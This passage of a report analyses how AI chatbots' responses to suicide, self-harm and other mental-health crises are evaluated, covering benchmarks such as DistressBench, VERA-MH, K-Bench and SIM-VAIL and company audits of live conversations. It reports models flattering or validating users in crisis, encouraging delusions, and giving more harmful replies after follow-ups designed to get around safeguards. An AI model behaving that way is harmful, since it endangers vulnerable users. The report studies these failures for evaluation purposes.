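In 35.3% of the study's conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one resource that the clinicians had specified. This sounds worse than it is, because the invented reply above would count as a miss for giving the crisis line but not suggesting company for the night. When Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations, 77% named a crisis line or emergency service, and only 5.5% offered no route to human help. That 5.5% corresponds to about 2% of all the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis.

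Some of the misses also come from scoring only the final reply. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the chatbot had offered a route to help earlier and didn't repeat it in the final reply. Rein and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the last reply is the one the user actually receives. But the user can scroll up to the earlier offer, and constantly repeating the same phone number would soon become annoying.

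#### What the ranking leaves out

Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply, more than twice the typical model's 320. Long replies have more chances to meet a criterion, and the rubrics don't deduct points for length. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan requires a longer reply, but someone in acute distress may not read a reply that long.

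The top of the table also deserves a close look because Meta's models took the first three places and the researchers work at Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. To check for favouritism among the judges, the researchers used a second panel with no Meta model on it. That panel put the same five models on top in the same order, although its stricter scoring lowered the median to 66.6%.

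Empty replies also complicate the comparison. Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final message in 7.5% of its runs, including 34.2% of those where the user grew more agitated but only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. Rein and colleagues scored every blank as zero, but all the blanks would have passed a test that rewards refusal. The researchers could not tell whether the filter that caused the blanks belonged to Anthropic or to the service through which they reached the model. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, scored higher overall (71.6% versus 69.4%) only because it left fewer blanks. It did slightly worse on the conversations that both models answered.

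It is also unclear how closely the score tracks good care. Clinicians said whether they would send each of 492 replies to the user. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for those they would not. The difference is small, and the clinicians hardly agreed on which replies to send (kappa about 0.05).

The models' judgements also often differed from the rubric. When shown a criterion they had failed, they could nearly always identify which of two replies met it. Without the criterion, they usually chose their own reply from the same pair, and often argued that it was right to leave out what the criterion required. DistressBench can't show whether the models have poor judgement or the clinicians asked for too much in a single message.

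### Simulated users

The user's messages in DistressBench are fixed, so the next message is the same whether the chatbot says something cold or kind. Several newer tests therefore have a language model play the user.

#### VERA-MH

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. Its developers work at Spring Health, a mental health care company. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 personas, each with an age, a level of suicide risk, a recent trigger and a tendency to be open or guarded about suicidal thoughts. Thirty personas each are at high, medium and low risk, and 10 are at no risk.

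A language model plays each persona in two conversations of up to 30 turns. The first simulated users were unconvincing because they wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then instructed the model to write more like the persona and to leave if the chatbot stopped being useful. Many simulated users now end the conversation in apparent frustration.

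Another model then judges the transcript by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, one at a time. The questions cover five areas: noticing possible risk, asking about it, guiding the person to human care, being supportive, and respecting the limits of an AI. Within each area, questions about the most serious failures come first. A typical question is whether the chatbot failed to give a crisis resource when the user needed one. If so, the judge rates the chatbot "high potential for harm" in that area and moves to the next. The judge gives a rating of "best practice" only if it reaches the end without finding a fault.

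VERA-MH is strict because one serious omission decides the rating for a whole area. Rein and colleagues cite a study in which Bentley's team ran VERA-MH on ten general-purpose models. None scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding the user to human care. Unlike DistressBench, VERA-MH also marks down help that is too long or overwhelming.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians would agree with the judge. Six clinicians rated 90 conversations from an earlier version with ten personas, three to each conversation. Chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between a GPT-4o judge and the clinicians' majority verdict. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the rubric together, so outsiders would probably agree less.

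In half of the 90 conversations, the judge found a serious failure because the chatbot had not properly checked whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. It found that a chatbot shared information about suicide methods in only two conversations. The models tested included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, so these rates are for older models.

#### K-Bench

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) covered more models and more kinds of risk. Its September 2026 results include 125 configurations of 33 models, where a configuration is a model with a particular system prompt and reasoning setting. Each configuration talked with the same 200 simulated patients, for up to 20 turns per patient. 160 of the patients were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, most of them from more than one. The other 40 had none of these risks. GPT-4o played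 every patient and scored the transcripts using a 47-item rubric. Kivira Health, whose chief technology officer co-led the study, paid for the platform.

Overall scores ranged from 81.2 to 99.0 out of 100. A separate "combined-risk" score covers clinical judgement (whether the chatbot recognises and interprets the risk) and risk exploration (whether it finds out more about the risk). This score ranged from 52.4 to 96.1, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. Most of the variation came from risk exploration, which averaged 79.9. Clinical judgement averaged 99.8, so the test barely separates models on it.

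K-Bench also tested whether a "therapeutic" system prompt helps by comparing 61 pairs of configurations that differed only in the prompt. The therapeutic prompt, which told the model to be a warm source of emotional support, raised the combined-risk score in 24 pairs and lowered it in 37. The weakest model gained almost 18 points. However, the prompt did not authorise models to screen for risk proactively, and models earn points for exploring risk, so some of the decreases may reflect models following instructions. Extra reasoning did not help on average either, raising the score in 9 of 30 comparisons and lowering it in 21.

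#### SIM-VAIL

A reply that would be fine for most people can harm a particular person. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) asks whether a door handle could have contaminated them, and the chatbot reassures them. They feel better for a while, which strengthens the habit of asking, and soon they ask again. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) built SIM-VAIL to look for this kind of harm and described it in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*. *Nature Medicine* later published the work as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*.

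Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment) and wanted one of six things, such as confirmation of a belief or permission to do something risky. Each of the 30 resulting types of user talked three times to each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. An LLM judge scored every turn for 13 kinds of risk.

Concerning behaviour tended to increase as the conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that reducing one kind of risk could make another worse.

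The simulated user in SIM-VAIL tries to provoke bad replies, and the conversation stops once the user succeeds or after ten turns. A persistent adversary would probably produce some rise in risk with any chatbot. The results are good evidence that users can gradually lead chatbots into bad replies, but they don't show how often ordinary users do. Ten turns is also much shorter than the spirals of hundreds of exchanges that Morrin and colleagues describe.

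Rein and colleagues collected 20 longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which human testers kept trying to elicit violations from one Gemini model. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often flattery or validation when the user was in crisis. The team also asked clinicians to rate the safety of individual replies, but dropped these ratings because the clinicians agreed little more than they would have by chance (kappa about 0.03).

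That result raises a question about SIM-VAIL, which depends on scoring each turn. In the study's first version, two judge models gave very similar scores, and the judge easily separated clearly risky conversations from clearly safe ones. But models can agree with each other where clinicians would not, and conversations between those extremes are harder to judge. According to Vowels and colleagues, the *Nature Medicine* paper found the automated ratings close to clinical ones.

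### Why K-Bench scores are so much higher

The best K-Bench configurations score above 95 even on the combined-risk measure, while the median on DistressBench is 71. Part of the gap comes from comparing top scores with a median, but the same models also score very differently on the two tests. The K-Bench figures below are for each model's best overall configuration with the plain system prompt.

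| Model | K-Bench overall | K-Bench combined risk | DistressBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.6 | 96.1 | 69.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.6 | 94.3 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.0 | 94.6 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.4 | 86.9 | 66.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.0 | 81.3 | 41.2 |

The marking rules explain much of this. K-Bench gives half a point when a chatbot partly meets an item, while DistressBench gives none. K-Bench's judge scores the whole transcript, so something the chatbot said earlier still counts. If the conversation never reached a point where an item applied, K-Bench leaves that item out of the calculation.

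The invented reply that scored 64% could score 92% under K-Bench's rules, with the same weights and the same conversation. This would happen if the reply partly offered a way to get through the next hour, the chatbot had suggested two messages earlier that the user call a friend over, and the judge considered the disclaimer not applicable. The chatbot would then earn 51 + 6 + 12 = 69 of 75 points.

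The combined-risk score also appears to be a simple average of the scores for clinical judgement and risk exploration, since the published averages fit that almost exactly. Nearly every model gets full marks for clinical judgement, which raises the combined score above the risk exploration score. A combined score of 96 corresponds to about 92 for risk exploration, and 90 to about 80.

K-Bench's items are also more general, which makes them easier to satisfy. It applies the same 47 items to every patient, while a DistressBench rubric may require a specific service or safety step that one clinician wanted for one situation.

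The scores are therefore more useful for comparisons within one test than as estimates of how often a chatbot is safe or how many people it fails. A score of 95, for example, doesn't mean that a chatbot is safe 95% of the time. Across K-Bench, DistressBench and VERA-MH, current models detect a crisis much more reliably than they follow it up. The weak point is exploring the risk in K-Bench, de-escalation and resources in DistressBench, and guiding the person to human care in VERA-MH. Three teams found this pattern with different cases, rubrics and judges, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one test.

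### Do the judges and simulated users behave like people?

K-Bench's judge and the DistressBench panel may be about equally good at matching clinicians. K-Bench's judge had 94.2% raw agreement with the clinicians' consensus, and the panel had 91.2% raw agreement with clinicians on the longer DistressBench conversations. The panel's kappa of 0.732 can't be compared directly with these percentages because kappa corrects for chance agreement.

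Raw agreement is easy to get when nearly all the verdicts are the same. The clinicians who rated DistressBench replies agreed on 92.8% of disclaimer criteria, mostly because the replies hardly ever contained a disclaimer, and their kappa was only 0.274. K-Bench's judge matched the consensus on clinical judgement 100% of the time, but if K-Bench's clinicians gave full marks as often as the judge later did, a judge that always gave full marks would have done almost as well. Agreement was 87.0% on risk exploration, which is harder to judge, and 77.5% on the severity of a patient's suicide risk, where pairs of clinicians agreed with each other only 65.7% of the time. The 94.2% also seems to include the transcripts researchers used to tune the judge's instructions, so it may be slightly too high.

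Missed harm is the more serious kind of error. Depending on the model, VERA-MH's judges caught 77% to 85% of what the clinicians' consensus rated as "high potential for harm". A developer who fixed every problem the judge found would still leave roughly a fifth of these high-harm problems in place.

False alarms become a problem as chatbots improve. In the VERA-MH validation, the GPT-4o judge flagged serious harm in about 6% of the cases where a clinician saw none, and missed about 19% of the cases where a clinician saw it. Serious failures were common, so these errors nearly cancelled out, and the judge gave the worst rating 21.8% of the time, compared with 23.9% for the clinicians. If a much better chatbot failed 1% of the time, a judge with the same error rates would report a failure rate of almost 7%. This is a rough estimate, because some of the judge's apparent errors reflect how individual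 clinicians rate.

#### Realism

VERA-MH's clinicians also rated the simulated users on a scale from 1 to 5, with a median of 4 for how realistic the person seemed and 3 for how realistically they communicated. The most common complaint was that the simulated users repeated themselves. The developers have since tried to fix this by improving their memory of what they had said.

The simulated users also didn't always behave as instructed. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the developers' instructions 71.6% of the time, and when they differed, the clinicians usually rated the risk lower. Ratings of how openly the users disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. Guarded users are the hardest to help, so if a model that should play a guarded person mentions suicide in its second message, the test becomes easier than intended.

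Clinicians may not be the best judges of realism. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people are often much more direct with a chatbot.

Vowels and colleagues compared simulated patients with real users. They took 50 voice conversations between real people and a chatbot called Amanda, split what the users said into chunks of about 20 words, and measured how similar these were in meaning to chunks from the simulated patients. The overlap was substantial. But the original studies of Amanda had excluded anyone who presented with risk, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4o talks like a person who is thinking about suicide, which is most of what it has to do in K-Bench.

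### From a test score to a real failure rate

Even with perfect judges and lifelike users, a test would measure the failure rate only for its own mix of cases. In DistressBench, 77% of users express their distress explicitly and 23% only hint at it. If a chatbot failed 5% of the explicit users and 20% of the others, its failure rate on the test would be about 8.5%. If half of real users only hint, the same two rates would produce a failure rate of 12.5% in real use. Nobody knows the real mix. In K-Bench, 89 of the 160 at-risk patients are in imminent danger, which is surely a much higher share than among ordinary users.

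An evaluator could correct for this by reweighting the test results to match real conversations, but would need data from production traffic. Without that data, the safest use of these tests is to compare models, or versions of the same model, on the same cases.

Most of these tests, including VERA-MH and K-Bench, access models through an API, so they miss safeguards in the app, such as helpline banners. They can also make an app look safer than it is if the app adds a long memory or a more flattering personality.

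DistressBench, VERA-MH and K-Bench are all in English, so a good score gives little evidence of how a chatbot responds to hints of suicide in another language, such as Indonesian. DistressBench's expected answers are also based on American crisis services, and VERA-MH's personas mostly reflect American users. Belli and colleagues warn against simply translating the test, because indirect references to suicide differ between languages.

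Developers can also train on a test once it is public. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, so memorising old ones is pointless, but its 100 personas and its rubric are public. A company could tune its model to ask those personas the right questions at the right time. It could also run the test several times and publish the best result.

Rein and colleagues keep half of their conversations private to detect this. Vowels and colleagues withhold all of K-Bench's patients, transcripts and judging instructions. This protects the test, but outsiders can't check whether the patients are believable or the marking is fair.

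## What companies measure on live conversations

Companies, unlike outside testers, have access to real conversations with their chatbots, so they can check what the chatbots said to people in distress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, have all published results based at least partly on such conversations. OpenAI's results cover by far the most people, but Slingshot published much more of the arithmetic behind its own.

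### OpenAI's October 2025 results

In early October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI says it defined the possible harms, began to measure them, asked outside experts to review its definitions, changed the model and the product, and measured again. To train the model and track how well it does, OpenAI uses detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe what a sensitive conversation looks like and which replies are desired or undesired.

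For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI reported three main results.

| Measurement | Conversations | Who judged | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | Real ChatGPT conversations | Not stated | GPT-5 of August 2025 | About 65% fewer non-compliant replies |
| Automated test | More than 1,000 difficult ones | Language models | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 91% compliant, up from 77% |
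| Expert rating | 630 replies in difficult ones | Psychiatrists and psychologists | GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired replies |

The production result matters most to users, but OpenAI did not give the rate of non-compliant replies before or after the fall. Across a million replies to people in crisis, a 65% fall would leave 35,000 non-compliant replies if the starting rate was 10%, but 3,500 if it was 1%. OpenAI was also adding other safeguards at the time, so the new model may not account for the whole fall.

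In the automated test, non-compliance fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%, which is close to the production figure. The match was worse in the other two areas OpenAI measured. For psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, non-compliance fell by 89% in the test and 65% in production. For emotional reliance on ChatGPT, it fell by 94% in the test and about 80% in production. One likely reason is that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. A new model will tend to score better on its predecessor's known failures, even if it fails in some new ways.

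The experts compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65% reduction would put the new model about 74% below GPT-4o, but the experts found reductions of 39% to 52%. The experts were judging difficult conversations, so the figures don't contradict each other.

Mistakes by the raters could also have made the improvement look smaller. The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If their disagreements were mistakes, each clinician could have been wrong about 15% of the time. With that error rate, if the true share of undesired replies fell from 40% to 10%, the share the clinicians marked as undesired would fall from 43% to 22%, a drop of 49% instead of 75%.

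#### What "compliant" means

OpenAI counts a reply as compliant if it follows the company's own taxonomy. More than 170 clinicians contributed, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's, so the standard isn't arbitrary. But OpenAI decides what goes into it, and a model trained on a standard should score well against it.

Some of the scores also use a narrower standard than "desired behavior" suggests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, uses a metric called "not_unsafe", the share of replies containing nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. The new model scored 0.926 on mental health and 0.976 on emotional reliance. Apart from rounding, these match the 92% and 97% that OpenAI's main announcement called compliant with desired behavior. The percentages therefore seem to measure how often replies avoided forbidden content. That is only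 part of good support, and most models already managed it on DistressBench.

The addendum gives two scores for self-harm. The model's score rose from 0.874 to 0.933 on conversations about intent, and from 0.805 to 0.890 on requests for instructions. Both pairs differ from the 77% and 91% in the announcement. The same update cut failures by 47%, 44% or 61%, depending on the automated test.

### When live and offline results disagree

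OpenAI runs "offline" evaluations on prepared conversations before release and "online" evaluations on real users. Its first online results often come from an A/B test, in which some users get a new model while others keep the old one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports both offline and online results, which sometimes moved in opposite directions. GPT-5.1 Instant handled signs of psychosis, mania or delusion slightly worse than its predecessor offline but slightly better online. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse on emotional reliance offline but improved online, with high statistical confidence. On suicide and self-harm, Instant showed no change online and Thinking improved, both with low confidence. OpenAI explained that the error bars are wide because bad replies in sensitive conversations are very rare and the A/B tests are small.

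The two methods also cover different conversations. OpenAI's offline cases are typically very long and already contain bad replies from older models, while online measurements include whatever users write. A model could improve in ordinary conversations while getting worse in the hardest ones.

#### Replaying real conversations

By 2026 OpenAI had another pre-release use for production traffic, called deployment simulation. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), researchers took past ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They deleted the last reply in each conversation, had the new model write another, and used an automated system to label any disallowed content. They did the same with the old model and compared how often each produced disallowed content.

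OpenAI forecast that disallowed mental health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of all replies, a drop of roughly 40% before rounding. In the same system card, OpenAI reported tests with simulated users that deliberately push for bad replies. In those tests, violations in mental health conversations fell from 18.0% to 0.9%, a drop of 95%. The forecast is probably the better guide to what users would notice, because it starts from messages people really wrote.

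The new model writes only the last reply, so the method can't show how a user would have reacted to it over the next twenty messages. OpenAI also warned that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. In October 2025 it had estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a failure rate of 0.02% of all replies can't refer only to those messages. The policy also covers isolated delusions, and some of the labels are probably wrong.

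OpenAI also used a lenient statistical test that accepted a 10% chance of a false result in each category and did not correct for checking many categories at once. The fall in bad mental health replies may be real, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI confirmed it in live traffic after release.

OpenAI excluded conversations with images or other media from this simulation. For its newer voice models, it reported results on synthetic prompts. The main model scored 0.84 on mental health and 0.98 on self-harm, compared with 0.57 and 0.72 for the earlier voice mode.

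#### A worse score that did not show up online

In August 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with updated versions of GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, did significantly worse than the old model on self-harm in conversations with adversarial simulated users. The share of replies that broke policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, though this was still below the 14.8% recorded for the May version of the old model. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in its online tests, so it released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

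One explanation is that the simulated users push much harder than real people do. Another is that the online test was too small. Suppose that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking and that the old model fails on 1% of those, a failure rate invented for this example. That is 5 bad replies per million messages. If the new model fails three times as often, a test with 100,000 messages per group would produce, on average, 0.5 bad replies from the old model and 1.5 from the new one, too few to tell the models apart. With 10 million messages per group, the averages would be 50 and 150, and the difference would be obvious. OpenAI did not say how large its test was, so its finding of no increase doesn't show which explanation is right.

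OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, describes safer replies to difficult production requests, but it has no separate figure for mental health.

### Risk that spans several conversations

Since May 2026, ChatGPT has carried notes called safety summaries from one chat to another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them when a conversation contains signs of serious risk. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and that ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

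With these updates, the rate of safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases rose by 50% in long single conversations, and by 39% when the risk was spread over several conversations. OpenAI did not give the rates themselves, but since a rate can't exceed 100%, the earlier ones were at most 67% and 72%. So on these deliberately hard tests, the earlier system must have failed at least a third of the time in the long single conversations and at least 28% of the time in the other cases.

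OpenAI also had the notes scored in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that most notes contain a small error, or that five in six are perfect and the sixth is badly wrong. The second possibility would be more serious because a false note about someone's state of mind could affect later chats. In ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with the notes and without them.

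All of these results come from internal tests. They are a good reason to give the model more context, but they don't show how many real users the notes have helped or how often ChatGPT has become needlessly cautious with someone who was fine.

### Anthropic's use of real conversations

In December 2025, Anthropic published results from tests of how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried a clear risk, in 86% of longer test scenarios, and 91% of the time in a test built from real conversations.

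For that test, Anthropic took conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared anonymously through the feedback button. A newer Claude model then had to continue them from the middle, as if it had written the earlier replies. Those replies came from older models, which had sometimes handled the conversation badly, and a model tends to stay consistent with what it has apparently already said. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73% and the older Opus 4.1 scored 36%.

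Anthropic points out that this measures whether Claude recovers from a bad start, not how often it responds well from the beginning. People who press a feedback button may also differ from those who don't. The 91% therefore doesn't show how often Claude fails in live use, and Anthropic did not publish a failure rate alongside it.

A similar test on sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, went much worse. In simulated conversations, Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. When continuing real older conversations, it corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time. Anthropic attributed this partly to training that had made the model warmer and less inclined to push back. Anthropic had not selected conversations with bad replies for this test, so it's unclear how many needed correcting. Even so, anyone who saw only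 the simulated result would have been far too optimistic.

Anthropic has also studied live traffic with an automated tool called Clio. Its main dataset was a random sample of about 4.46 million Claude.ai conversations from April 2025. Anthropic found that Claude resisted what the user wanted less than 10% of the time in coaching and counselling conversations, usually for safety reasons. Users' messages also tended to become more positive as a conversation went on. This shift is mildly encouraging, but messages might also become more positive when Claude confirms a user's delusion.

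### The Ash audit

The most detailed published audit of live mental health conversations covers Ash, which is much smaller than ChatGPT or Claude. Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research.

An LLM judge assessed every conversation four times for signs of suicidal ideation or NSSI. If Ash's risk classifier had also caught a conversation that the judge flagged, the user would have seen a banner with crisis resources, so the researchers didn't review it further. Two psychologists read the flagged conversations that the classifier had missed. They decided whether the user had really shown signs of suicidal ideation or NSSI, and whether Ash's model had offered crisis resources in its replies. They agreed on 97% of the conversations, and a third psychologist settled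 the disagreements.

In September, a conversation went to the psychologists if at least one of four runs flagged it. This gave the psychologists more work than they could sustain, so in December the researchers required three flags.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
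| Sent to the psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as true cases | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, with resources from the model | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| Confirmed, with no resources at all | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three failures involved nonsuicidal self-injury. One user later reported that the urge had passed. Another used an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of a session. The third promised to reach out to a person, but Ash didn't provide a crisis line until two sessions later.

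Ash had no failures in December, but this is weak evidence that it had improved. If the three failures had been distributed at random among the 80 confirmed cases, all three would have been in September about 17% of the time. The stricter threshold doesn't explain the difference, because the judge had flagged each of the three failures at least three times.

#### Three failures out of how many?

The failure rate depends heavily on what one divides by.

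| Three failures as a share of | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 800 | 0.38% |
| Flagged conversations, minus those the psychologists rejected | 536 | 0.56% |
| Estimated crisis conversations in the sample | About 200 | About 1.5% |
| Confirmed cases that the classifier missed | 80 | 3.75% |

The 0.015% is the chance that a randomly chosen conversation contains a failure. It is low mainly because most users weren't in crisis, so even a chatbot that ignored every crisis would have a low rate.

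Stamatis and colleagues highlight a rate of 0.38% for Ash failing to give crisis resources, calculated over all 800 flagged conversations. The psychologists found no suicidal ideation or non-suicidal self-injury in 264 of these. Ash could not fail by this measure in those conversations, so including them only makes the rate look lower. The paper's methods section defines the main measure as a share of confirmed cases, which excludes the 264.

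Removing the 264 leaves 536, which is probably still too many, because the psychologists never read the 456 conversations that the classifier had caught, and some of those were surely false alarms. The random sample described below suggests that about 1% of all conversations, or about 200 of the 20,000, were true cases. Three failures among 200 would be 1.5%. Most people would want to know how often Ash offers nothing to someone who is at risk, and this is probably the closest answer. It is a rough estimate, since the number of true cases could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to about 430.

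The 3.75% is the model's failure rate only on cases the classifier had already missed. With 80 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 11%. The rate for self-injury alone is probably higher, since all three failures involved self-injury and the 80 cases also include suicidal ideation.

By the same figures, the classifier appears to have been the weaker layer. Even if all 456 cases it flagged were real, it missed 80 of 536 true cases, or 15%. If there were only about 200 true cases in total, it missed around 40% of them.

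#### The random sample

Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read the random sample of 600 conversations, without knowing the judge's or classifier's results, to look for cases the judge had missed. The judge had flagged all 6 true cases, and Ash had given crisis resources in each of them.

Six successes out of six are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 46% in such cases (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The paper reports an upper bound of only 0.50% because it applies the rule of three to all 600 conversations. Both bounds are correct, but the paper's is a share of all conversations rather than of true cases. If 1% of conversations are true cases and Ash fails in half of them, it fails in 0.5% of all conversations.

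The sample was also too small to find failures as rare as those in the main audit. At a rate of 3 per 20,000, 600 conversations would contain an average of 0.09 failures. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, the sample would have about a 40% chance of containing none.

Stamatis and colleagues estimate that the 20,000 conversations contained between 3 and 5.5 failures, after allowing for cases the judge might have missed. The estimate assumes that Ash handles the missed cases as well as the ones the judge finds, but the missed cases may well be more subtle, and therefore harder for Ash too.

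The judge's decisions depend heavily on its instructions, which the paper prints in full. Under them, the judge should not flag a conversation if the user is resisting an urge to self-harm and has ways of coping, and it should treat an explicit promise not to act as strong evidence of safety. A therapist might reasonably do the same, and the instructions include a warning that a false alarm can damage a user's trust. But Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, notes in *Chatbot Safety* that most people who die by suicide deny any intent when asked. He found the Ash results reassuring but called the number of missed cases a lower bound.

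#### What the simulations would have missed

One Ash user invented a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how strong they were. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages because they didn't mention suicide or self-harm. The model used earlier parts of the user's conversations to interpret the code, and offered crisis resources. A test designer would be unlikely to think of this case, and a test of single messages couldn't include it.

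Real conversations also trigger odd false alarms. According to the judge's instructions, Ash's detection system had reacted to a user signing off with "Byee" and to conversations about end-of-life care. Only live data can show how often the classifier and the model fail together, which matters more to a user than how either performs alone.

The same paper reports different results from four published tests, rerun on Ash and six general-purpose models. Every model scored close to 100% on two of them, SimpleSafetyTests and a set of long conversations designed to wear down a model's safeguards, so those two tests could not distinguish between the models.

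The models did differ on the 30 questions about suicide. On the five questions that clinicians had rated high risk, Ash, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 3 Flash never gave a direct answer, while GPT-5.1 did so 79% of the time. But Ash also often failed to answer directly when a direct answer would have been useful. It gave a direct answer 25% of the time when asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, while the other models did so at least 74% of the time. When a user asked for advice about their own suicidal thoughts, though, Ash answered directly 93% of the time, more often than any of the others.

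Ash's lead on the prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate depended on the topic and the wording. DeepSeek V3 did better on substance use, where 4.1% of its replies were harmful, compared with 9.9% of Ash's. On self-harm and suicide, only 0.4% of Ash's first replies were harmful. After a follow-up message designed to get around the safeguards, the share rose to 10.0%, close to Gemini 3 Flash's 10.5% and GPT-5's 13.0%.

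These tests used the models alone, so they can't show how the finished products compare. The live audit tested a finished product, but only Ash, so it can't show whether Ash is safer than ChatGPT either.

#### Who was counted, who did the counting, and what counted as success

Every conversation in the audit came from a user who had agreed to share data for research. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that these users may differ from others in how distressed they are, how much they trust Ash and how they use it. Someone who is hiding suicidal thoughts from everyone may be less likely to agree, in which case the audit would miss some of the hardest cases.

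Four of the paper's authors work for Slingshot, and a fifth, Matteo Malgaroli, has received research funding from it. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the researchers reported their failures, published the judge's instructions and tightened their claims with a blinded sample, which is more than most companies have done. But the transcripts are not public, for privacy reasons, so readers can't check whether other clinicians would have confirmed more than 80 cases or judged some of the 77 responses inadequate.

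The audit counted a response as a success if the user received crisis resources from either the model or the banner, so a warm reply and a cold one count the same if both include a crisis line number. Stamatis and colleagues themselves warn that a crisis script is not the same as good clinical engagement, and that judging safety by hotline text alone can mislead.

Insel writes that there is little data to suggest that showing people a crisis line is effective. He cites a single study of uptake, in which roughly a third of users said they would follow through. Nobody verified how many contacted a crisis service, and Insel thinks the true figure is probably far lower.

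## How privacy practice limits review inside companies

OpenAI and Anthropic hold a vast number of conversations in which people describe their mental health, but their staff read very few of them. This is partly because there are too many to read, and partly because privacy rules determine how long a conversation is kept, who may open it and for what reason. These rules protect people who may have told a chatbot things they have told nobody else, but they also make it harder for a company to find out how its chatbot responded to them.

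### What the companies keep

A ChatGPT conversation stays in the user's account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless the company has to keep it for security or legal reasons or has already unlinked it from the account, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Temporary chats stay out of the user's history and out of training unless the user saves them, but OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

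Anthropic gives more detailed retention periods for consumers in *How long do you store my data?* and for businesses in *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

| Data held by Anthropic | Usual maximum |
|---|---|
| Chat that the user has deleted | 30 days |
| Chat that the user allows for training | 5 years, de-identified |
| Chat that the user sends as feedback | 5 years |
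| Chat flagged for breaking the usage policy | 2 years |
| Safety classifier scores for a flagged chat | 7 years |
| Business traffic through the API | 30 days |
| The same, with a zero-retention agreement | None, or 30 days for the most capable models |

Anthropic may therefore hold a classifier's score for years after it has deleted the conversation, when nobody can check whether the score was right.

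Deletion also makes verification bias worse. Suppose two people in crisis each delete their chat the next morning, and the classifier flagged one chat as a policy violation but missed the other. The company could keep the flagged chat for two years but would erase the missed one within a month. An evaluator looking for missed cases a year later would find mostly cases the classifier had caught. People may also be especially likely to delete a chat about suicide, for example because they share a phone with a partner or parent.

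Under its stricter zero-retention agreements, OpenAI never logs what customers send or what its models reply. If the maker of a mental health app had such an agreement, only the maker, not OpenAI, could later review the app's conversations.

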